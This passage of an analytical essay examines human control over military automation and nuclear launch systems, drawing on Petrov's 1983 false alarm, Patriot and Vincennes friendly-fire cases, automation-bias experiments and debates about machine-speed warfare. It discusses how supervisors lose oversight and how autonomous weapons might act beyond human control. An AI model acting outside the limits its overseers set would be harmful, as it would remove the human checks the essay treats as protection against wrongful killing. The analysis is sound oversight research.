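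The same fear can push a country to automate its launches. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack had killed its leaders. According to later accounts by people who worked on it, designers considered a fully automatic version but left the last step to officers in a bunker. This arrangement could keep a human in the loop even if no political leader had decided to launch during the attack.

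The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons. An inspector would need access to some of the most secret software a state possesses, and engineers could change it the next day. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found in *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) that existing initiatives focused mainly on human control of nuclear decision-making and that no dedicated framework covered the wider use of AI in nuclear systems. In October, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) still found limited clarity about what individual states meant by human control.

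### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where Soviet officers monitored early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

He had no proof that the alarm was false. In later interviews he said that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the attack. Investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

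Petrov's job was to judge the warning, and he could not order a launch. A rule that protected only the leader's decision would have allowed Soviet engineers to replace him with software that reported the five launches to the high command. The leader would still have decided, but based on a false report. The case is a good argument for a rule that also covers the people who inform a decision, as the 2022 review does.

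Petrov may not have single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for the radars, which would have found nothing. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to launch would have required confirmation from several systems. Russia had an interest in making its safeguards sound reliable, and nobody can know how Soviet leaders would have responded.

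Petrov's case does not show that people are generally good at catching false alarms. He later said the odds that the attack was real were about even, and he thought other officers on that shift might have reported it as genuine. If the missiles had been real, his report of a false alarm would have used up some of the little time Soviet leaders had to respond.

An earlier American false alarm shows the limits of Petrov's reasoning. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Petrov expected a real war to begin with an attack like this. Officers rejected the alarm after checking the satellites and radars directly. In both cases people had reason to question the computer's report, but in 1979 independent evidence settled the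 matter. Software can also compare sensors, provided its designers have allowed for the possibility that the software itself is wrong.

### O'Shaughnessy's case for moving onto the loop

General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded NORAD and US forces in North America, called in 2020 for a human "on the loop" in defending the continent. DiNapoli quotes his answer to Senator Gary Peters that February. O'Shaughnessy said that some systems had a human in the loop and that in others "the human is the loop", presumably because people had to carry out or connect every step themselves. He wanted machines to do the work they "can and should" do, so that the armed forces could decide "at the speed of relevance". People would handle the "key areas" in which they had to make the ethical and moral decisions.

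The change he wanted matters for the first of the three human jobs because NORAD also warns the president of missile attacks. An officer in the loop who failed to act could hold back a real warning, while an officer on the loop who failed to act could let a false one reach the president. He did not propose that machines should launch nuclear weapons, which was a different command's responsibility.

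The argument from speed is stronger for some threats than for others. An officer has time to spend two minutes checking a warning when a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, but perhaps not when a low-flying cruise missile appears on radar shortly before impact. For long-range missiles, software could immediately send the president an alert marked "unconfirmed" while an officer examined the data. The president would lose no time and would know that nobody had yet checked the warning.

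### Could a machine decide more humanely?

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, challenge the belief that a person using AI will make better wartime decisions than the person or the AI would alone. Their article, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, compares officers to the television character Lucy, who hides chocolates in her clothes when a conveyor belt brings them faster than she can wrap them. Hill and Gerras expect that officers who face too many decisions will approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the AI or change its settings without permission. If officers approved recommendations in bundles, their army might still claim to have a human in the loop, but the human would really be on the loop.

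The article is about intense conventional war, and only its editor's introduction mentions nuclear weapons. The conveyor belt is a poor comparison for a nuclear launch, which is a single decision. But Hill and Gerras end by suggesting that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk "may produce more compassionate choices" than a person advised by an AI, and this could apply to a nuclear launch too. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants to be less human, for example less capable of complex thought, when told that an algorithm had selected the applicants. A president might likewise find it easier to destroy a city that a computer had selected.

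This is weak evidence for letting the computer decide. The research was about job applicants, and it compared people's reactions to two kinds of selection. It did not compare human decisions with a machine's. If AI advice does make its users less compassionate, governments could change the advice or have people present the options.

It is also unclear what a compassionate machine should do. Suppose missiles are on their way and retaliation cannot stop them or save anyone. A machine built to minimise deaths at that moment would not retaliate. But if the enemy knew this, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter an attack. A machine built to retaliate anyway, to keep the threat credible, might do so after a false alarm. A president faces the same dilemma, but an enemy cannot inspect the president's reasoning in advance, and the president can still decide not to retaliate.

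Engineers can simulate a nuclear crisis, but they have no record of real nuclear exchanges on which to test a machine's judgment, and one failure could be irreversible. These are reasons for a fixed rule requiring human control of launch, even if presidents aren't wise or kind. Such a rule also avoids an argument during a crisis about whether the machine has become good enough. The drawback is that it protects bad human decisions as well as good ones.

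Some of that drawback is avoidable, because a person's order can be necessary for a launch without being sufficient. A machine could warn a president that the radars contradict the satellites, or delay the launch for a second check. But if a machine could block a launch, an enemy who hacked it could disarm the country. A warning that the president could override would not carry that risk.

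## How well people supervise automated systems

Human-on-the-loop control depends on supervisors doubting the machine when it is wrong, as Petrov did, and leaving it alone when it is right. They must do this routinely, often within seconds. Evidence about how well they manage it comes from a few accidents in real operations and from many experiments in which nobody was in danger.

### Patriot and the friendly aircraft of 2003

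The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, keeps its operator in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, where the radar picture is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely.

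Hawley, an Army psychologist, had more than 35 years' experience with such systems. By his account, the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles came too fast for an operator to control each step, and the Army came out of the war too confident in it. The Army then cut training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks, and after the 2003 accidents one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

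Just before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery's crew. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide. They checked for the transponder signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

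The crew lacked almost everything that might have made them hesitate. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land also fitted it. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

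The crew had a minute, which is longer than many supervisors would get, but it was of little use because they had nothing to check the computer against. The British summary describes them as launching the missile and does not state the system's mode, so they may have mistakenly approved the launch rather than failed to veto it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

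Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that they could take a second look before any shot, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters, who had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. A battery fired as soon as its launcher was ready. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

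An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly found that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software", as quoted in MIT Technology Review.

Two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts in that war hit friendly aircraft. The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This made another accident less likely, but if more ballistic missiles had arrived, permission would often have come too late to stop them.

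### The crew that misread a correct display

In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's computer was tracking correctly. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that fighters also used. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first contact and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the aircraft for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision.

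Early on, an operator reported a transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, although the airliner was sending a different one. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but the transponder reader did not automatically follow the selected target. It stayed pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

After that, several of the crew were convinced they were facing a fighter. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain's decision, a petty officer reported the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The tapes show that it was climbing steadily and had reached nearly 13,000 feet when the ship launched its first missile. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the report without checking the readout on his own console. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people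 under stress unconsciously distort evidence to fit the story they expect.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still low enough to attack and was not answering warnings.

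Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, present the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The 1988 report contradicts them. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and the crew had first designated the contact "unidentified assumed hostile". The crew did misread good data, but this was not a case of people rejecting a machine's good advice.

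The difference affects which remedy would work. Telling a crew to trust the machine more would not have helped the adviser, who never looked at its altitude reading. The captain's large screen could not show altitude, and Crowe recommended exploring a way for it to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

Misidentification remains a problem for ships' crews. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both pilots ejected safely. The aircraft was mistaken for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

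### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. It tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more, which were partly hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

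Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. The estimated rate of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a little more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

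These figures measure how often people relied on AI, whether or not they were right to do so. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so taking advice may have been sensible. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people comes from a small group, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

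In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent.

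Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The adjustment for practice scores matters because cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right and civilians 52 percent. Knowledge and experience of AI, the main factor in the nine-country study, did not predict these errors, but the sample was much smaller and the analysis did not test for a curved relationship.

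Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. This is doubtful, because the AI was right in only about half the trials, which would mean that cadets rejected its advice nearly nine times out of ten when it was correct. The count presumably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

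The main result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. Students were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests the centaur model's claim about teams by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many kinds of work, from classifying images to writing text, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

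On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as an operator does when deciding whether to fire or hold.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding them lowered its performance by 0.54. One team of researchers found both patterns using the same AI accuracy and the same screen layout:

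| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the better people are at a task, the better they judge when to overrule the machine.

AI has improved so much since 2023 that the averages are now mostly of historical interest, but the pattern behind them may last longer. As software becomes better than people at recognising targets, more military operators will make results less accurate by having the final say, as the people judging hotel reviews did.

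An operator who slightly lowers the score on ordinary targets may still be worth having as a fail-safe if they stop the one shot that would have hit an airliner. The experiments mostly measured ordinary performance, so they provide little evidence about whether people are good at catching such rare mistakes.

### Why supervisors miss faults

Rare faults are hard to catch because people stop looking for them. In a hypothetical example, a gun's software misidentifies one track in 1,000, and an officer who sees 20 tracks a week encounters an error about once a year. If the error rate falls tenfold, the officer will see one about once a decade, which is longer than most postings. The improved gun makes fewer mistakes, but the officer gets less practice at spotting them and has more reason to expect nothing is wrong.

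An Army general who wrote to Hawley's laboratory after the Patriot accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Research on simpler automation also gives reason for concern. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

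Skills also fade when a machine does the work. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army moved people out of these jobs before they became fully proficient. Supervisors who do less of the work themselves may be slower to notice a problem and even slower to take over.

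A first answer can shape how people see everything after it, which psychologists call anchoring. On the Vincennes, the early report of an F-14 made later evidence look like signs of an attack. The anchor can also be a person's own opinion. In the aircraft experiments, most people kept their first answer, though the results don't show whether they were anchored or just confident.

Supervisors can trust an automated system too much or too little. The Patriot crews trusted theirs too much. But in a mass missile attack, a supervisor who keeps interrupting a reliable defence may let missiles through. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives a peacetime example of how intervening can do harm. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the angle of climb, and manual corrections make a crash more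 likely. According to the Navy's manual, the pilot should watch closely but "attempt to remain out of the loop".

Trust also depends on people's confidence in their own ability. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, each extra practice aircraft that participants identified correctly made them about one percentage point less likely to change their answer on AI advice. This is reasonable if their confidence reflects real skill, but if it doesn't, the worst supervisors may be the ones who most readily overrule the machine.

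### What training, warnings and delays achieve

After 2003 the Army retrained its Patriot crews. Instructors taught them that the system could be wrong, showed them how to question its classifications, and added exercises based on the two accidents. The Army also added another layer of oversight to firing decisions. By 2017 Hawley still saw similar errors in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. He thought courses were still too short and relied too much on rote drills. He gives no error rates from before and after the retraining, so it may have helped without solving the problem.

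Telling people how uncertain the machine is has had disappointing results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither showing an AI's confidence nor explaining its output made a significant difference on average. In the nine-country study, describing the AI as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised switching by less than two percentage points.

Cadets responded more strongly to such descriptions. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was not. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the researchers chose the correct and incorrect advice at random, so the "tested" source was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets were trusting its description. Such trust is useful when an army describes its systems accurately, but the Patriot crews had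 also believed what their army told them about the system.

The evidence on forced delay comes from the accidents and is mixed. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but the standby rule introduced afterwards, a kind of forced delay, failed because one ambiguous order ended it. A delay therefore helps only if people use it well, and against a real missile it takes time that the defenders need.

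Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's should make their judgment more independent. All participants in the two aircraft experiments answered first, but wrong advice still changed some of their minds. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they do not measure how much answering first helped.

Another option, which Scharre recommended, is to divide the work between the person and the machine instead of having the person check the machine's whole answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. The combination beat both the person and the machine by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review in which Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people verify the machine's output independently,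 and warn that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust.

### From the laboratory to the battery

The aircraft experiments resemble combat in their time limits. Participants had seven to ten seconds, less than the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets, though Kahn and colleagues think that report was probably wrong. In other ways, the experiments are very different from operating a Patriot battery at night.

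The AI in the experiments was wrong half the time, while a system in service might go months without a serious error. Cadets finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes, too quickly for boredom to set in. They also had to answer every question, whereas a supervisor on the loop may get no prompt. The errors that matter most for on-the-loop control are errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system has not alerted them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure these.

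In the easier rounds, participants could also find the right answer by looking carefully, which the Tornado crew could not do. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes a similar problem in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). Twenty hours into a firefight in August 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. No machine had misled anyone, and checking the sources against each other had only made the mistake more convincing.

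Ramos thinks AI that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but wants people to still decide whether to kill in close ground combat. The AI would be checking the person, which is the reverse of on-the-loop control, so laboratory results on people checking machines can't be used to predict how well it would work.

Soldiers may do better or worse than experimental subjects. They have more training and far more reason to be careful, but they are tired and frightened, and the enemy is trying to deceive them. An army could learn more by inserting false tracks into exercises as long as real watches, without telling the crews, and publishing how often the crews stopped the shot.

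## Whether human control survives faster machine decisions

Predictions that people will lose control of war often rest on three premises about speed. Machines can find and attack targets faster than people can judge whether to attack them. Rivals will use that speed, so each side has to use it too. And a person controls an attack only if they have time to judge it. If all three are true, human control will end in any war between advanced armed forces.

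All three are plausible for some kinds of fighting, especially defence against fast missiles. But the first hardly matters for most planned attacks, because the target will still be there in an hour. The third is the most disputed, because a commander may be able to control a weapon through decisions made before launch.

Scharre, who developed the centaur model, predicted in *Foreign Affairs* (2024) that military competition would probably end in war "executed at machine speed and beyond human control". In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his 2023 book, he quotes Chen Hanghui of a Chinese army college, who calls the point at which the human brain can no longer keep up a "singularity". Two American writers, John Allen and Amir Husain, call such fighting "hyperwar". Scharre thought hyperwar was probably decades away, if it came at all, and he wants governments to agree on limits before then.

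### Eight seconds for ten missiles

These figures are illustrative. A ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 900 metres a second, so it will arrive in 33 seconds. The ship's system needs 10 seconds to track it, and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it. That leaves an officer eight seconds to decide whether to fire.

If ten missiles arrive together, the officer has eight seconds in total, or 0.8 seconds for each. Suppose judging one track takes four seconds. If the ship fires only with approval, the officer can approve two shots, and eight missiles get through. If the ship fires unless the officer objects, it engages all ten tracks, but the officer has checked only two. If one of the ten is really a friendly aircraft, there is a one-in-five chance that the officer checks it in time.

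The officer could instead make one decision about the whole attack and spend all eight seconds on it. Crews use the Phalanx gun in roughly this way. Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that when too many missiles are coming, an operator can switch on the algorithm and let it shoot them down. The operator then decides whether the ship defends itself automatically, but not which tracks it shoots at.

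Faster machines can also give people more time. If software cut the tracking time from 10 seconds to four, the officer would have 14 seconds to decide instead of eight. A better radar that detected the missile at 60 kilometres would leave about 42 seconds, because tracking and interception would take no longer. But a missile flying twice as fast, detected at 30 kilometres, would arrive in 17 seconds, too soon for the ship to stop it even with nobody in the loop.

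In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026), a researcher at the US National Defense University, defends a broader form of the first premise. Annett argues that events on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace now interact too quickly for people to follow without help. This is probably true, but no commander has ever followed a whole war in detail.

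DiNapoli argues that people's inability to check a machine's decisions independently does not prove that their control is an illusion. He compares the person in charge to a conductor, who doesn't have to play every instrument. The comparison works as long as the conductor can hear a wrong note. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, whom DiNapoli is answering, fear that people will have neither the time nor the ability to assess the data except through the machine. The person in charge would then be like a conductor who knew only what the orchestra reported about its own playing.

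### A strike with hours to spare

Suppose an air force plans to bomb ten storage buildings at dawn, six hours away. Loading the aircraft takes an hour and the flight takes two, so an officer has three hours to review the targets, or 18 minutes for each. The officer has the same amount of time whether software picked the ten buildings in a second or analysts picked them in a week.

| | Ten missiles | Ten buildings |
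|---|---|---|
| Time left for decisions | 8 seconds | 3 hours |
| Time for each target | 0.8 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Time needed to check one | 4 seconds | 15 minutes |
| If the officer must approve | Two shots, and eight missiles get through | The officer checks all ten, and doubtful ones can wait |
| If the officer can only veto | Ten shots, eight of them unchecked | The officer checks all ten and can cancel any of them |

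The officer runs short of time only if somebody adds targets. With 500 buildings on the list, one officer would have about 22 seconds per building, but 50 officers sharing the list would again have 18 minutes per building. Commanders can choose the length of the list and the number of reviewers, but not the speed of an enemy missile. Machine speed therefore does not force them to skip the checks, although it makes a long list tempting.

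Many attacks fall between these two cases. If a mobile missile launcher will drive away in 20 minutes and a weapon takes 12 minutes to reach it, people have eight minutes to decide. That is enough time to look at a recent picture and ask a question, but not to investigate thoroughly.

Weapons are also often much slower than the software that guides them. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, and an operator with a working radio link can use that time to check the target. Horowitz told Schneider that Ukrainian drones have gained some ability to finish an attack by themselves because Russian jamming often cuts the link in the last kilometre. At that speed the last kilometre takes 36 seconds, which is enough time to intervene, but the operator has no way to reach the drone. Slower fighting would therefore not restore control, whereas a fibre-optic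 cable would as long as it stayed intact.

### Whether rivals force the pace

Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and make bad decisions, but faster. Scharre, who repeated the question on the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls the danger an arms race in speed. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* describes human review as potentially both a safeguard and a "structural disadvantage" against an opponent that doesn't use it.

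A country may speed up its decisions because it fears that a rival is faster, even if the rival isn't. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, links the American drift towards automation to the perception that China is making decisions faster than humans can react, which makes hesitation look like a liability. Filler worries most that commanders will use the machines as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgment.

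Horowitz is the best critic of this premise. He argues that armed forces care more than anyone else that their weapons work, because their own people's lives depend on them. He also thinks the US military is too cautious to field a drone swarm that might run out of control. He worries more about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust its advice too much, since they may lack the training and procedures that guide troops in the field. These leaders usually have more time to think than a gun crew, so slowing machines down would not solve that problem.

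The Patriot air-defence system's record in 2003 partly supports Horowitz. According to Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026), the US military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq after the system shot down a second friendly aircraft. Patriot's speed was of little use once the military no longer trusted it. But the United States was winning that war easily and could be careful, while a country under heavy missile attack might leave a faulty defence switched on.

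A military's self-interest also protects its own soldiers better than it protects civilians. Users will soon stop supporting a drone that sometimes attacks their own side, but they have less reason to withdraw one that sometimes mistakes a farmer's lorry for an army lorry, because it may still help them win battles.

DiNapoli objects that the argument from rivalry could be used against any restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons. He is right that a rule can be worth having even if following it brings a military disadvantage. But troops can protect themselves against gas with masks and suits, which made gas easier to give up. There may be no equivalent protection against an enemy who always shoots first.

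People can also give up control without any pressure from a rival. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Horowitz, described using an AI coding tool that needed his permission for each step. After approving many steps, Schneider found a setting that let the tool continue without his permission. It saved time, and nothing had gone wrong so far. An officer who has approved hundreds of correct recommendations may likewise want to let the system proceed without approval.

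### A command for autonomous warfare

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command reflects pressure on the Pentagon to move faster. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants the command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces. It is to have "service-like authorities", powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare for it.

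In a one-page memo dated 30 November, the project's leaders gave the team until 31 December to consult Congress about the command's powers and until 7 January 2027 to send the president a nominee for commander. Creating such a command requires legislation, but according to Vincent, the memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

The command's mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment that costs more than the drones. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Replicator, an earlier programme with similar ambitions, aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025. Liang reported that in June 2026 a Senate committee endorsed human responsibility for autonomous weapons but also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the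 technology.

These plans are good evidence of pressure to field uncrewed systems in large numbers, but weaker evidence of pressure to remove people from decisions, since an uncrewed drone may still have a pilot on the ground. In the public accounts, Hegseth and the memo emphasise cost, quantity and quick adaptation, and do not call for weapons that fire before a person can react.

Operators can run short of time even when each drone is slow, if there are enough drones. Suppose that 50 operators supervise 1,000 drones, and each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes. Each operator then has 20 drones and gets a new target to check every 30 seconds. If a proper check takes two minutes, the force needs 200 operators. A command that has to keep costs down will be tempted to let the drones decide instead of hiring another 150 people. Staffing and budgets may therefore make the second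 premise true before any enemy fields a faster weapon.

### Control before activation

The main reply to the third premise is that people can make their decisions earlier. The Pentagon's Craig Martell said in 2024 that a human could not be in the loop for every autonomous decision. But he also told The Washington Times (2024) that there would always be "a responsible party who understands the boundaries of the technology" and who takes responsibility for deploying it.

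In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, develop this reply. They imagine a commander who sends an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour. The commander sets the area, the rules of engagement, how confident the software must be before it attacks, and when it must abort. The system records everything it does. They ask whether another person clicking "approve" in the final second would add anything, especially if that person had been awake for 18 hours and could see only what the machine showed them, and they think the click might become a ritual.

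They also repeat a comparison by another retired general, John Murray. A young soldier who correctly identified 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. This is a good reason not to assume that having a human fire the weapon guarantees accuracy. But recognising a tank is only part of the decision, and flash cards don't test whether the viewer can spot an enemy decoy.

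Hurried human approval of each attack may be worthless, but a commander's advance decision isn't necessarily an adequate substitute. The advance decision amounts to control if it stops the weapon from making attacks the commander would have refused. If the commander has merely agreed to be responsible for whatever the weapon does, the decision is only authorization.

For example, a commander might order a drone to attack warships during the next hour in a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic. Warships are fairly easy to recognise and little is likely to change in an hour, so the commander has something close to control over what the drone attacks. If the order is to attack armed men in a town over the next three days, the commander cannot know who will be there, or whether a man with a rifle will be trying to surrender. The commander can approve those attacks in advance but has no practical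 way to rule out attacks on the wrong people.

Limiting a weapon's search time and area can greatly reduce the risk that it encounters a civilian vehicle its software would mistake for a tank. Suppose such a vehicle enters the search area once every ten hours on average. The weapon has about a 10 percent chance of encountering one if it searches for an hour, and about a 91 percent chance if it searches for a day. Halving the area might roughly halve the risk for the one-hour mission, although it would also leave fewer real tanks to find.

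Testing software beforehand helps humans control it only if the battlefield resembles the test conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Project Maven's image recognition, which engineers had first trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. At the start of the Russian invasion, it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until engineers added satellite images of the country. A commander who relied on the earlier tests would not have known how the software would perform there.

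Rules of engagement are harder to set in advance than a time limit. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and trust them to work out what this means. Engineers using fixed rules would have to define "starting a war" in terms a sensor can measure. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that language models could weigh the context and the stakes more flexibly. That is plausible, but the commander would then be trusting the model's judgment instead of making the decision beforehand.

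Moving control earlier also spreads responsibility among more people. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that authority is spread across designers, commanders and operators, so it is less clear who caused a particular result. They overstate the existing safeguard by writing that Directive 3000.09 requires human involvement in every engagement.

DiNapoli thinks investigators can still assign responsibility. In his example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat within a small area, and it kills a civilian. If several men there wore blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff set the limits too broadly. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, its designers and testers may be at fault. If it could never tell the two colours apart and nobody told the commander, those who trained its users may be responsible. DiNapoli concedes that responsibility may be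 hard to establish in practice and that doing so depends on good records. Even with perfect records, investigators could only decide who should answer for the death after it had happened.

In the second part of their essay, Annett and Giordano write that as autonomy increases, human judgment "shifts" into design and policy, and that the main loss is deliberation at the moment of action. Their solution, SYNTHComm, would let the level of autonomy vary with the mission, require human approval when a situation reached set thresholds of escalation, and keep logs that others could audit. They want more human involvement when risks are high and more autonomy when time is short. They do not explain what should happen when both are true, as they often would be in a missile attack, even though the argument from speed depends on that case.

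### Circuit breakers

Financial markets also have machines that act too fast for people to supervise, and automatic pauses in trading are a partial remedy. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. During the fall, an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices steadied after trading resumed. US stock exchanges now usually stop all trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7 percent in a day.

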